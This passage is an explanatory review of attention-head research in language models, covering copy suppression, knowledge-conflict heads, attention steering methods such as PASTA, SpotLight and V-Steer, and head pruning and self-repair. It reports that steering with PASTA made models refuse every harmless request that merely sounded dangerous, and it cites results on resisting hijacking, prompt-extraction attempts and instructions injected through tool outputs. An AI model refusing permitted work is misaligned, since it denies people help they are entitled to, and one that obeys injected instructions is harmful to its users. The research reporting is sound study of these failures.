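The increase in correct answers is more informative than the fall in answers that repeat the prompt's number. A damaged model might stop repeating that number because it can no longer answer sensibly, but it would be unlikely to give the correct one. The models evidently had enough information to count the objects, and the selected heads kept that information from determining the answer. Huang cautions that an ablation alone does not establish a specific role, so the comparison with random heads from the same layers is an important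 part of this evidence.

Removing the heads had little effect on tasks where the image and text agreed. When the models were asked directly how many objects there were, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 76.89 to 81.24 percent, while that of the other two models changed by about one point. When the models were asked to repeat a true sentence about an image, which requires copying, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 100 to 96 percent and the other two did not change. Either some copying does not need these heads, or other heads can take over.

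The same heads also affected answers about colour. When a prompt gave an object the wrong colour, such as a purple banana, LLaVA-OneVision accepted the error in 99.04 percent of cases before the ablation and 4.79 percent after it. The rate fell from 79.73 to 20.28 percent in Qwen2-VL and from 85.22 to 44.58 percent in Janus-Pro.

Many of these heads are in the first layers, whereas Jiang and colleagues found driving heads mainly in the middle and later layers. The studies differ in their models, tasks and scoring methods, so the findings may not conflict. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, the two most influential heads were the same in Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. These models process images differently but use the same underlying language model, Qwen2, which suggests that the copying comes mainly from the language model. The study selected only heads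 whose removal corrected answers, so it does not estimate how much other heads counteracted the false number.

### Suppressing a predicted copy

In language models, researchers had already found heads that consistently lowered the score of the right answer on certain tasks. They called these negative heads. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them in GPT-2 Small and found that it is useful on ordinary text. The head is L10H7, head 7 in layer 10, with both numbers starting from zero. Given the words "All's fair in love and", it works in three steps:

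1. Earlier layers predict "love" as the next word, because it has already appeared in the text.
2. The query of L10H7 at "and" reflects that prediction and matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends to that word.
3. The head's value and output matrices convert the attended word into a push against the same word. The logit of "love" falls, which makes "war" more likely.

McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in a blog post, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, that GPT-2 Small completes "All's fair in love and" with "love" when L10H7 is ablated. Copy suppression thus requires both a prediction and an earlier occurrence of the predicted word.

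McDougall and colleagues first checked the mechanism in the head's weights. For 84.70 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that fall most. They then used the vector for a predicted token as the query and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The predicted token was the best match in 95.72 percent of cases. In 78.24 percent of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token in real text, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

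They then measured how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. They built a reduced version of the head that responds only to the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly, and can only lower those tokens' logits. If $\pi$ is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, $\pi_{CS}$ the distribution with the reduced head and $\pi_{MA}$ the one with the head's direct effect mean-ablated, then

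$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{CS})}}{\overline{D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{MA})}} = 0.769$$

The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the bars denote averages over a large collection of web text. If the reduced head reproduced the original's effect perfectly, the result would be 1. The remaining 23.1 percent could include other functions or forms of copy suppression that the reduced head does not capture.

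L10H7 in GPT-2 Small looks harmful on a narrow task such as completing "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "John". Some heads copy "John" to the output. L10H7 detects their prediction, attends to "John" and lowers its logit. A researcher who scored heads by the logit of "John" minus that of "Mary" would therefore classify L10H7 as pushing toward the error, even though the model still answers correctly.

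On ordinary web text, however, ablating L10H7 raises the model's loss, the penalty for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 percent of cases where the head had its largest effect and found that copy suppression explained 80 percent of the sample. The head also reduces overconfidence, which most heads increase, but it is unclear whether this is why the head forms during training.

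Suppressing a name can help or hurt the prediction, depending on which name it is. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models throughout training on sentences like the one about John and Mary. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name to the repeated one in only 31.7 percent of prompts, well below chance. Its average loss on general text kept falling over this period, and so did not reveal the problem.

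Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the wrong preference to heads that copied the repeated name. In the 160-million-parameter model, they selected 21 of the 144 heads using one set of prompts and replaced their outputs with averages on another. This raised the right name's logit by 0.804 relative to the repeated name's. The gain was 0.285 in the model with 410 million parameters and 0.381 in the model with one billion. They also replaced the value vectors at the repeated name's first mention with those of the other name. The heads' push then shifted toward the substituted name, as expected if they copied it.

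A head that suppresses the repeated name develops later. In the finished 160-million-parameter model it contributes to the right answer, but during the early dip it directed less than 1 percent of its attention to the second mention of the name. Across the three model sizes, copying the corresponding head's mature parameters into the early model recovered 35 to 68 percent of the improvement in logit difference reached by the end of training. Suppression helps here because the repeated name is the wrong answer, whereas L10H7 in GPT-2 Small looks harmful on the same task because it suppresses the right name.

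### Preferring facts by suppressing copies

L10H7 also affects how GPT-2 responds when a prompt contradicts a fact it has memorised. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* used prompts that state a falsehood, for example that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then repeat the sentence without its last word. The model can either copy the false answer or give the true one from memory. L10H7 and another head, L11H10, favour the true answer. Multiplying these heads' attention to the false word by 10 raised the number of true answers to 10,000 prompts from 412 to 5,274.

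The heads may recognise and suppress false statements, or they may suppress any answer that the model is about to copy. To distinguish the two, the researchers replaced each falsehood with the true statement. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, they should then have had little effect. Instead, strengthening the heads by a factor of 5 reduced the share of correct answers to below 90 percent, and a factor of 10 reduced it to below 70 percent. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70 percent with a factor of 10, often producing "the" or "also" instead of the answer.

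These results support general copy suppression, but they also show that many of GPT-2's true answers required little factual recall. In 62.3 percent of its prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, as when a car's name includes its manufacturer. When the heads were strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 answered 71 percent of these prompts correctly but only 23 percent of the others. Part of the apparent increase in factual recall may therefore be copying from elsewhere in the prompt.

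In the larger Pythia model, heads L18H10 and L24H5 favoured the true answer for some categories of answer, such as locations, languages or organisations, and the false one for others. Their average effects on the logit difference over the whole dataset were 0.00 and 0.03. Ranking heads by these averages would make both look irrelevant, although L24H5's effect had a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts.

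### Heads that carry both context and memory

Some methods for controlling conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory assume that different heads handle the two sources. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), Jin, Cao and colleagues scored every head by its importance for the memorised answer and for the answer in the context. They called the top 5 percent on each score memory heads and context heads, respectively. If the two groups are separate, removing one should make the model rely on the source that the other handles.

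Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that this division is unreliable. They gave Gemma-2b questions about capital cities after either one false sentence or a longer, persuasive paragraph supporting the falsehood. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer after a false sentence, and how removing them affected both answers.

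| Head (layer, number) | Context answer: sentence | Context answer: paragraph | Memorised answer: sentence | Memorised answer: paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Removing the last two heads makes the model follow the context more when it is given a false sentence, but follow its memory more when it is given a false paragraph. Li and colleagues call this superposition of contextual information and memory, meaning that the same head can contribute to both and the balance depends on its input.

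The pattern also appears in whole attention blocks. Removing almost any block made the memorised answer less likely when the prompt had no conflicting statement, but more likely when it had a persuasive false paragraph. In a third situation, the prompt had a single false sentence. Removing the block gave an improvement in all three situations for only 6 of the 26 attention blocks.

Removing more heads can help less than removing fewer, even when removing each one helps on its own. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one helped the memorised answer, then removed several together on prompts with a false paragraph. The answer's probability was 0.03 in the unmodified model, 0.12 without the top head and 0.24 without the top three, but only 0.14 without the top ten. Removing an early head changes the input to later ones, so a head that was harmful in the original model may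 become helpful.

Their method, Just Run Twice, or JUICE, tries to avoid this. It first selects heads whose effects point in the desired direction across different kinds of conflict, using as few as four examples. Some heads help when strengthened and others when weakened. The method then runs the model once without changing it and stores the selected heads' outputs, $o_h^{(1)}$. During a second run, it adds a scaled copy of each stored output to the head's new output:

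$$\tilde{o}_h = o_h^{(2)} + \lambda_h \, o_h^{(1)}$$

A negative $\lambda_h$ weakens the contribution that the head made in the original run, and a positive one strengthens it.

An example with two heads shows the difference between one run and two. Suppose a later head normally adds 3 to the logit of the false answer in the context and 1 to that of the memorised answer, and relies on an earlier head to find the answer in the context. If we remove the earlier head, the later one adds 0 to the false answer but still adds 1 to the memorised answer. Removing the later head in the same run deletes this useful contribution. JUICE with $\lambda_h = -1$ instead subtracts the stored contributions of 3 and 1 from the new ones of 0 and 1. This leaves −3 for the false answer and 0 for the memorised one, so the model favours the memorised answer.

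Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified transformer with two layers and one head per layer. Training this model to recall memorised facts and to copy from context can produce a head that does both. The proof shows how such a head could arise, but not that the heads in Gemma arose this way.

They compared JUICE with Jin and colleagues' method, PH3, and with a version that uses JUICE's selection of heads but only a single run. The table shows average accuracy in percent over six sets of factual questions whose correct answers were the memorised ones. Each cell gives Gemma-2b first and Llama 2 7B second.

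| Method | No false statement | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.1 / 82.5 | 11.3 / 25.9 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| PH3 | 61.2 / 80.6 | 41.1 / 82.0 | 42.4 / 54.5 |
| One run | 76.7 / 80.2 | 59.4 / 74.4 | 52.7 / 71.1 |
| Two runs | 79.1 / 82.2 | 75.3 / 82.5 | 73.4 / 83.0 |

PH3 nearly matched JUICE on false sentences in Llama 2 but did much worse on paragraphs, so a fixed division into memory and context heads can work for one kind of prompt and fail on another. The second run increased Gemma's accuracy by about 16 points on false sentences and 21 on false paragraphs. It also helped when the goal was to follow the context instead of memory, raising average accuracy from 52.4 to 66.2 percent in Gemma and from 48.6 to 66.6 percent in Llama 2.

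### Sorting heads into good and bad

L10H7 reduces GPT-2's loss on web text, but it pushes against the right name in a sentence about John and Mary and reduces correct answers when the prompt states the truth. Calling the head good or bad without naming the task would therefore mislead anyone deciding whether to intervene on it. A head's label should specify the error, the kind of prompt and which other heads are active.

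More limited labels can still be useful. The driving heads that Jiang and colleagues found on object questions also drove errors about attributes and relations, and the counting heads affected answers about colour. In all of these tests, however, the image was right and the text was wrong. Jiang and colleagues leave to future work the cases where the image misleads. If a driving head generally makes a model follow the user's text, removing it could cause more errors in those cases.

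Choosing heads whose effects have the same sign across several kinds of prompt, as JUICE does, reduces this risk. Researchers also need to test the chosen heads together, because removing ten heads can work less well than removing three, even when removing each one alone helps.

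## What happens when every head is treated alike

Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer by comparing their logits. Head A adds 2.0 to the right answer's lead, head B subtracts 2.5, and all other heads together add 0.2. The lead is therefore −0.3, so the model chooses the wrong answer. The table shows how changing A and B affects the lead.

| Change | Head A | Head B | Other heads | Lead |
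|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.0 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Halve A and B | +1.0 | −1.25 | +0.2 | −0.05 |
| Remove A and B | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Halve B only | +2.0 | −1.25 | +0.2 | +0.95 |

Halving both heads shrinks the error without correcting it. Removing both corrects it, but only because the other heads happen to favour the right answer slightly. It also removes A's strong contribution to the right answer. Halving B alone keeps that contribution and gives the right answer a much larger lead.

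If we multiply both heads by $\lambda$, the lead is $0.2 - 0.5\lambda$, which is positive only when $\lambda$ is below 0.4. If we multiply only B, the lead is $2.2 - 2.5\lambda$, which is positive when $\lambda$ is below 0.88. Making the lead positive therefore takes a cut of more than 12 percent to B alone, or more than 60 percent to both heads. Multiplying all heads, including the others, by the same positive factor never changes the sign of the total.

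This sum leaves out the effects of these changes on later layers and covers only suppression. Reweighting attention toward the right text can correct B while leaving A alone or strengthening it, so changing every head doesn't have to weaken the ones that already work. The main drawback of reweighting is that heads stop attending to other text.

### What a head loses when its attention moves

If a head puts a share $p$ of its attention on the chosen text, and an intervention multiplies the weight of that text by $m$ relative to everything else, the new share is

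$$p' = \frac{m\,p}{m\,p + 1 - p}$$

PASTA multiplies the weight of all other text by 0.01, so $m$ is 100. A head with 10 percent of its attention on the chosen text then puts 0.10/(0.10 + 0.009), or about 92 percent, of its attention there, while the share on everything else falls from 90 to 8 percent. If this head had been copying information about a person's name from earlier in the prompt, it would now copy very little of it.

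Two later methods act on all heads but choose $m$ differently. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes InstABoost, which adds a constant $B$ to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens, so $m = e^B$. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) describes SpotLight, which acts only where the instruction's share is below a target, and sets $m$ to the target divided by the current share. The table applies the formula to four heads, using $B = 2.5$, which Guardieiro and colleagues tried on a small artificial model, and SpotLight's usual target of 10 percent.

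| Share before | PASTA's factor | Constant bias of 2.5 | Target of 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% | 11% | 9% |
| 10% | 92% | 58% | 10% |
| 50% | 99% | 92% | 50% |

The same rule therefore affects different heads very differently. PASTA's factor can raise a head's attention on the instruction from almost nothing to half of its total, which is a good reason not to apply it to every head. The constant bias has little effect on heads with very little attention on the instruction. SpotLight instead does not change heads that already attend to the instruction, and raises the attention of the rest to just under the target.

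When heads are steered toward one part of the input, the attention it gains may not come from the parts competing with it. *Inherited Heads* (2026) steered 100 selected heads in Ultravox, a model that takes audio as input, toward one of six segments of a recording. With a weak bias, 82 percent of the attention that segment gained came from the other five segments. With a very strong bias, only 17 percent did, while 42 percent came from the text of the prompt and 41 percent from the attention sink, a token that absorbs attention without contributing much content. These heads already tracked segments before the intervention, so selecting suitable heads does not guarantee that a strong bias takes attention only from the competing material.

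### PASTA on all heads

PASTA's 2023 experiments compared steering selected heads with steering all of them. Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B a short biography followed by an instruction to state the person's occupation in JSON, and marked the instruction as the text to emphasise. Without steering, 60.0 percent of the outputs were valid JSON. Steering 53 heads that had done well in individual tests raised this to 96.6 percent, but steering all heads lowered it to below 60.0 percent.

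Their explanation is that steering every head amplifies the instruction but weakens other information the model needs. Steering heads unrelated to the instruction does not help convey it and disrupts their normal function. The arithmetic above makes this plausible, since PASTA's factor redirects even heads that had barely attended to the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of selected heads. With more heads, the model followed the format more often, but beyond some point it gave the correct occupation less often. On a second task, replacing "he" and "she" with "they", compliance also rose with more heads, but fluency eventually fell. Steering all heads produced less valid JSON than steering none, so compliance must also fall once enough heads are steered.

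Steering even a moderate number of selected heads can make the content of outputs less accurate. In GPT-J, steering 153 heads raised the share of valid JSON outputs from 28.8 to 91.5 percent, but the share with the correct occupation in valid JSON fell from 25.1 to 18.6 percent. The steered model followed the formatting instruction so closely that it often failed to provide the requested content, although it had learned nothing new about the format.

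This comparison is limited evidence against uniform steering in general, because Zhang and colleagues used a factor of 0.01 throughout their main experiments. It shows that a change this strong is harmful when applied to every head, but a weaker one might have done better.

### V-Steer on selected heads, all heads and the rest

V-Steer, the July 2026 method that scales cached value vectors, provides a cleaner comparison. Zeng and colleagues applied the same edit to different sets of heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They used Control Illusion, a benchmark in which the system message and the user's message make conflicting demands that a program can check, such as answering in upper or lower case. The benchmark has simple and rich versions of the instructions, and two prompt templates called Pure and Task.

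V-Steer selects the heads through which the user's instruction adds more to the logit of the model's first word than the system's instruction does. Zeng and colleagues steered these heads, all heads, a random half, and the complement (the heads V-Steer did not select). The table shows how often the model followed the system message, in percent. An output counts as collapsed if any sequence of five words or tokens occurs in it more than twice.

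| Heads steered | Simple/Pure | Rich/Pure | Simple/Task | Rich/Task | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 10.8 | 6.6 | 7.3 | – |
| Selected | 83.5 | 79.8 | 85.6 | 79.2 | 0.02 |
| All | 83.9 | 81.2 | 86.3 | 80.6 | 0.29 |
| Random half | 58.6 | 59.6 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 0.35 |
| Complement | 5.4 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 10.8 | 0.38 |

In all four settings, compliance was 0.4 to 1.4 points higher when all heads were steered than when only the selected heads were. The only harm in this comparison was a higher collapse rate, so anyone who measured compliance alone would have seen no reason to select heads.

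Roughly one output in 5,000 collapsed when selected heads were steered, and one in 345 when all heads were. The rates differ by a factor of about 14, but both are so low that a few more or fewer collapses could change the ratio considerably. The comparison also lacks a collapse rate for the unsteered model, so it is unclear whether steering the selected heads causes any collapse. Still, even a small absolute difference would matter in an application that produces millions of replies.

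Steering the complement, the heads that were not selected, gives the best evidence that selection found the relevant heads. Compliance stayed close to the unsteered level, slightly lower in one setting and a few points higher in the two rich settings, but the collapse rate was the highest. In this experiment, the unselected heads therefore contributed little to the benefit of steering and probably caused most of the harm. The number of steered heads alone cannot explain the harm, because steering all heads caused less collapse than steering a random half.

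Steering a random half of the heads recovered about two thirds of the gain in the simple/Pure setting. The effect is therefore spread over many heads, and a partly wrong selection can look successful if it is compared only with no steering. Zeng and colleagues also selected heads using gradients, which account for effects through later layers. With this selection, compliance was within about one point of the original selection's in every setting, and the collapse rate was again 0.02 percent.

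The toy sum helps explain why all-head steering kept its benefit here. Halving A and B weakens a useful head along with a harmful one. V-Steer instead strengthens the system instruction and weakens the user's within each head, so a head that already favoured the system instruction usually favours it more. Selection may also be less narrow than it sounds, because in Llama 3.1 8B four heads share the same values, and V-Steer edits them if any one of the four qualifies. If a quarter of heads qualified independently, this rule would edit $1 - 0.75^4$, or 68 percent, of the shared values.

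*IDEEA* (2026) suggests why unrelated heads can cause harm in another kind of steering, which adds a vector to each head's output. The vector is the difference between the head's average outputs on examples with and without some concept. In many heads, a classifier trained to detect the concept is right only about half the time. The vector for those heads is mostly noise, so adding it disturbs the model without moving it toward the concept. *IDEEA* therefore steers only the heads where the classifier is most accurate.

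Concern about such side effects also shapes newer attention-steering methods. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) changes about a quarter of the heads in each steered layer to avoid disrupting unrelated attention patterns. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) steers 100 heads, following PASTA's recommendation. These design choices add no evidence about what would happen if the methods changed every head.

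### Costs that remain after selection

V-Steer has a low collapse rate, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores on ordinary benchmarks. These benchmarks have no conflicting instructions to locate, so Zeng and colleagues strengthened the whole system message and weakened the whole user message, still only in the selected heads. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.1 to 57.6 percent. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and BBH, which tests reasoning, fell by 2.3 and 1.9 points.

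Some loss is unsurprising, because the user message contains the question the model has to answer. A weaker cut to that message reduces both the loss and the benefit. The table gives compliance in the simple/Pure setting, again with whole messages as the edited text.

| Multiplier on the user message | MMLU accuracy | Compliance with the system message |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.1 | 6.8 |
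| 1.00 | 64.2 | 42.5 |
| 0.75 | 64.2 | 60.6 |
| 0.25 (default) | 57.6 | 82.9 |

Strengthening the system message lowered the MMLU score by 1.9 points, even with the user message left at full strength. Reducing the user message's strength to 0.75 raised compliance by another 18 points without lowering the MMLU score further.

Steering can also do harm when the two messages agree. On IHEval, a broader benchmark of instruction conflicts, Zeng and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on prompts where the user's instruction was consistent with the system's, so an ideal method would change nothing. The average score fell only from 55.6 to 53.6, but resistance to hijacking, where a user tries to take over the model's task, fell from 66.2 to 57.6. Resistance to attempts to extract information the model should withhold fell from 64.1 to 56.6. V-Steer's selection rule compares how much each instruction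 contributes through a head but does not test whether the instructions conflict, so it can select heads when nothing needs correcting.

Safety scores can hide damage as well as reveal it. When Zeng and colleagues strengthened the system message further, resistance to hijacking sometimes appeared to improve because the model had stopped writing coherent text. A reply of repeated fragments counts as resisting the attacker, even though it doesn't follow the system message. This is another reason to report the collapse rate next to the score an intervention is meant to improve.

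The benefits were also smaller on IHEval than on Control Illusion. With conflicting instructions, V-Steer raised Llama 3.1 8B's overall score from 11.4 to 38.3, and to 47.6 when a reminder of which message has priority was added. Without that reminder, the score on instructions injected through tool outputs stayed at zero. Zeng and colleagues compared V-Steer on selected heads with V-Steer on all heads only on Control Illusion, so the near-equal compliance they found may not carry over to these harder conflicts.

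Other selective methods have similar side effects. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews an experiment that added vectors to selected heads of LLaMA-7B to make its answers more truthful. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 30.5 to 42.3 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions. However, the model became worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its average loss rising from 2.16 to 2.41. Huang argues that researchers need separate measurements of whether an intervention reaches its target and whether the model keeps its abilities.

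The heads that are useful to steer may also be the ones where steering does harm. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) examined steering that adds a vector to the heads' queries, which can move attention away from tokens that a head needs. The paper's score for this risk was near zero for most heads and high for roughly 10 to 20 percent. On TruthfulQA, steering only the high-risk heads changed the model's behaviour more, and reduced its usefulness more, than steering the heads that best distinguished the target concept. Excluding the high-risk heads from steering would therefore remove much of the benefit.

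*Don't Lose Focus* proposes continuing to steer the high-risk heads but removing the part of the added vector that is likely to misdirect their attention. The remaining heads get the original vector. Applying the correction to them as well mostly weakened useful steering, because they had little harmful movement of attention to prevent.

### The case for changing every head

The main practical argument for uniform methods is that they avoid choosing heads. PASTA chooses them by testing each head on examples from several tasks, and the resulting choice may not suit a new model or instruction. Guardieiro and colleagues also argue that choosing is unnecessary if the change is small, because a head that gives almost no attention to the instruction will still give almost none after that attention is multiplied by a modest constant. The table of attention shares supports this for a head that starts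 at 0.1 percent, but a head that starts at 1 percent rises to 11 percent with a bias of 2.5. The argument therefore depends on the size of the bias and on how many heads start with a small but not negligible share.

They support uniform boosting with a simplified theory in which an instruction and the rest of the prompt supply competing rules. Let $m$ now be the number of instruction rules that apply and $k$ the number of competing rules. Adding $B$ to the scores of the instruction rules multiplies the strength that a competing influence needs to override them by approximately

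$$\frac{m\,e^B + k}{m + k}$$

With one instruction rule, four competing rules and a bias of 2.5, the factor is about 3.2. The competing rules may include details the model needs for its answer, and these lose influence too. The theory predicts that a large bias will make the model follow the instruction but neglect the user's question. Guardieiro and colleagues found that, in a small model trained to apply logical rules, a bias of 2.5 made failures harder to induce and lowered normal accuracy only from 99.6 to 99.3 percent.

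The theory assumes that attending to a rule helps to apply it, but some heads, such as GPT-2's L10H7, suppress the words they attend to. Whether such heads matter for instruction following is an empirical question. On 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B, InstABoost matched or outperformed both PASTA and SpotLight, so any harm from these heads did not cancel the benefit of boosting.

Venkateswaran and Contractor defend a different uniform rule, SpotLight, which acts only where attention to the instruction falls short. They argue that a fixed boost can overcorrect when a model already attends to the instruction, and that SpotLight avoids this. They compared it with PASTA on IFEval, whose instructions are easy to check, such as a minimum word count. The table shows the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction.

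| Model | Unsteered | PASTA, selected heads | SpotLight, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

SpotLight did better in all seven models. When the researchers marked the relevant facts, it also improved answers on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two of ten paragraphs. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering all heads necessarily deprives a model of the information it needs.

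PASTA, the selective method, caused the more serious side effect in tests of refusal. The researchers marked a system instruction that told the model to refuse requests on harmful topics, then included harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "blow up" on social media. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless request. SpotLight slightly improved performance on these requests on average, although Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B got slightly worse.

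These comparisons do not isolate the choice of heads, because PASTA and SpotLight also differ in strength. A mild change to every head can do less damage than a hundredfold change to a few dozen. With an extreme target, however, SpotLight made Qwen2.5 7B produce incoherent text. Guardieiro and colleagues report that SpotLight made answers less relevant in their tests, and they attribute this to too little attention being left for the rest of the prompt. That explanation fits high targets better than the usual 10 percent target, which leaves at least 90 percent of attention for other text in every head that SpotLight changes.

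Researchers may also change every head to compare models on equal terms. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. Strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but are not nested, reveal which rule a model learned.

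Many models that learned nesting had heads whose attention tracked the points where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. In some models these heads always attended to such points, while in others they attended either to them or to the remaining tokens, depending on how the string ended. To test whether the models relied on these patterns, the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. They changed all heads at once because one model can contain both kinds of head, and removing only one kind would have left the other active in some models but not in others.

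Flattening attention in every head made models with the first kind of head worse at rejecting badly nested strings and models with the second kind better at it. The second kind had therefore been interfering with the nesting rule, even though its presence predicted that a model would follow that rule. Changing all heads at once cannot show which head was responsible, but the researchers found the same pattern when they ablated heads one at a time. On strings like those in training, flattening every head lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percent on average, so testing only on such strings would have missed most of the effect.

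## How the rest of the network responds when a head is removed

In 2019, two research groups found that translation models kept working after losing many of their attention heads. A model may keep working without one head because other heads compensate for its loss. A uniform intervention weakens those other heads too, so we can't conclude from these findings that suppressing every head would do little harm, or that there is no need to choose heads carefully.

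### Pruning heads

Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from an English-to-French translation model and scored its output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. The encoder, which reads the source sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. Removing a head changed the score significantly for only 8 of them, and in half of those cases the score rose.

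They then removed all but the best head in one layer at a time. Most layers worked about as well with one head as with 16. The exception was the last layer in which the decoder, the part that writes the translation, attends to the source sentence. Keeping only one head there lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points.

Removing heads throughout the model was more damaging than removing them from one layer. Michel and colleagues started with the heads that a gradient-based estimate rated least important. The translation model could lose 20 percent of its heads before quality fell noticeably, and BERT, a language model tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another, could lose 40 percent. Performance dropped sharply beyond those points. In a later blog post, they put the upper figure at 60 percent for some tasks and models, and warn that tests on one layer don't measure the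 compounding effect of removing heads across the model.

The effects of removing heads one at a time do not sum to the effect of removing them together, because heads can duplicate each other. If two heads copy the same word and one copy is enough, removing either head alone has no effect, but the network loses the word if both are removed. Testing every combination is impractical, since 96 heads have 4,560 pairs and about $8 \times 10^{28}$ subsets.

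Unlike uniform suppression, pruning in this order also spares the most important heads. The results therefore favor choosing heads over treating them all alike.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model and lost only 0.15 BLEU points. On film and television subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model. To remove heads, they multiplied each head's output by a trainable gate, added a penalty for open gates and continued training the encoder, so the remaining heads could adapt. This shows that a model can learn to work with few heads, but a model that someone edits while it is running gets no such training.

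The heads that Voita and colleagues could remove only at the end of this process had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) also suggests that some heads are necessary and others spare. In its simplified mathematical model, a layer with $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features to detect can lose about $H - F$ heads without much damage, so with 16 heads and four features, about 12 are expendable. The pruning procedure rescales the remaining output to keep its overall strength constant, unlike ordinary suppression.

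### Measuring self-repair

Duplication is one reason why a removal can have little effect. Another is that later parts of the network change their own outputs in a way that compensates for the missing head, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it in three steps:

1. They ran the model on a text and recorded the logit of the correct next token, along with the head's direct effect, the amount that the head itself adds to that logit.
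2. They ran the model on the same text again, but patched in the head's output from an unrelated text, which is called resample ablation.
3. They compared the change in the logit with the change in the head's direct effect.

The difference is the self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Replacing its output with one that has little to do with that token reduces the direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If nothing else changed, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3 (−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3). The table shows other possible outcomes for the same head.

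| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |

In the last row, the loss is larger than the head's own contribution because later components perform worse without its output. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. It can happen when a later head relies on an earlier one to locate a name. A negative result means something different for a head that originally lowered the correct token's logit. If its direct effect was −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, the result is −0.3, even though later components offset part of the expected 0.5 increase.

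The formula gives only the net result. A self-repair of 0.3 could be 0.5 of compensation minus 0.2 of breakage, and a result of zero does not prove that later components were unaffected.

Rushing and Nanda tested heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on ordinary text, concentrating on the 2 percent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. When they removed a head in the later layers, the rest of the network often made up for part of the lost effect on average. The amount of compensation varied widely between tokens, from almost none to more than the original loss, and for some heads the direct effect hardly predicted the effect of removal.

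Suppressing a head to correct an error may help less than expected from the head's direct contribution. For example, removing a head that directly adds 0.5 to the wrong answer's logit may lower that logit by only 0.2. A small effect from removing one head therefore does not show that the head contributes little in the intact model.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first saw self-repair while studying how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how the model does this using 26 attention heads in seven classes. Heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers ablated them, other heads, which they called backup name movers, contributed more to the correct name. The heads that suppress copied names, including L10H7, also suppressed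 the correct name less.

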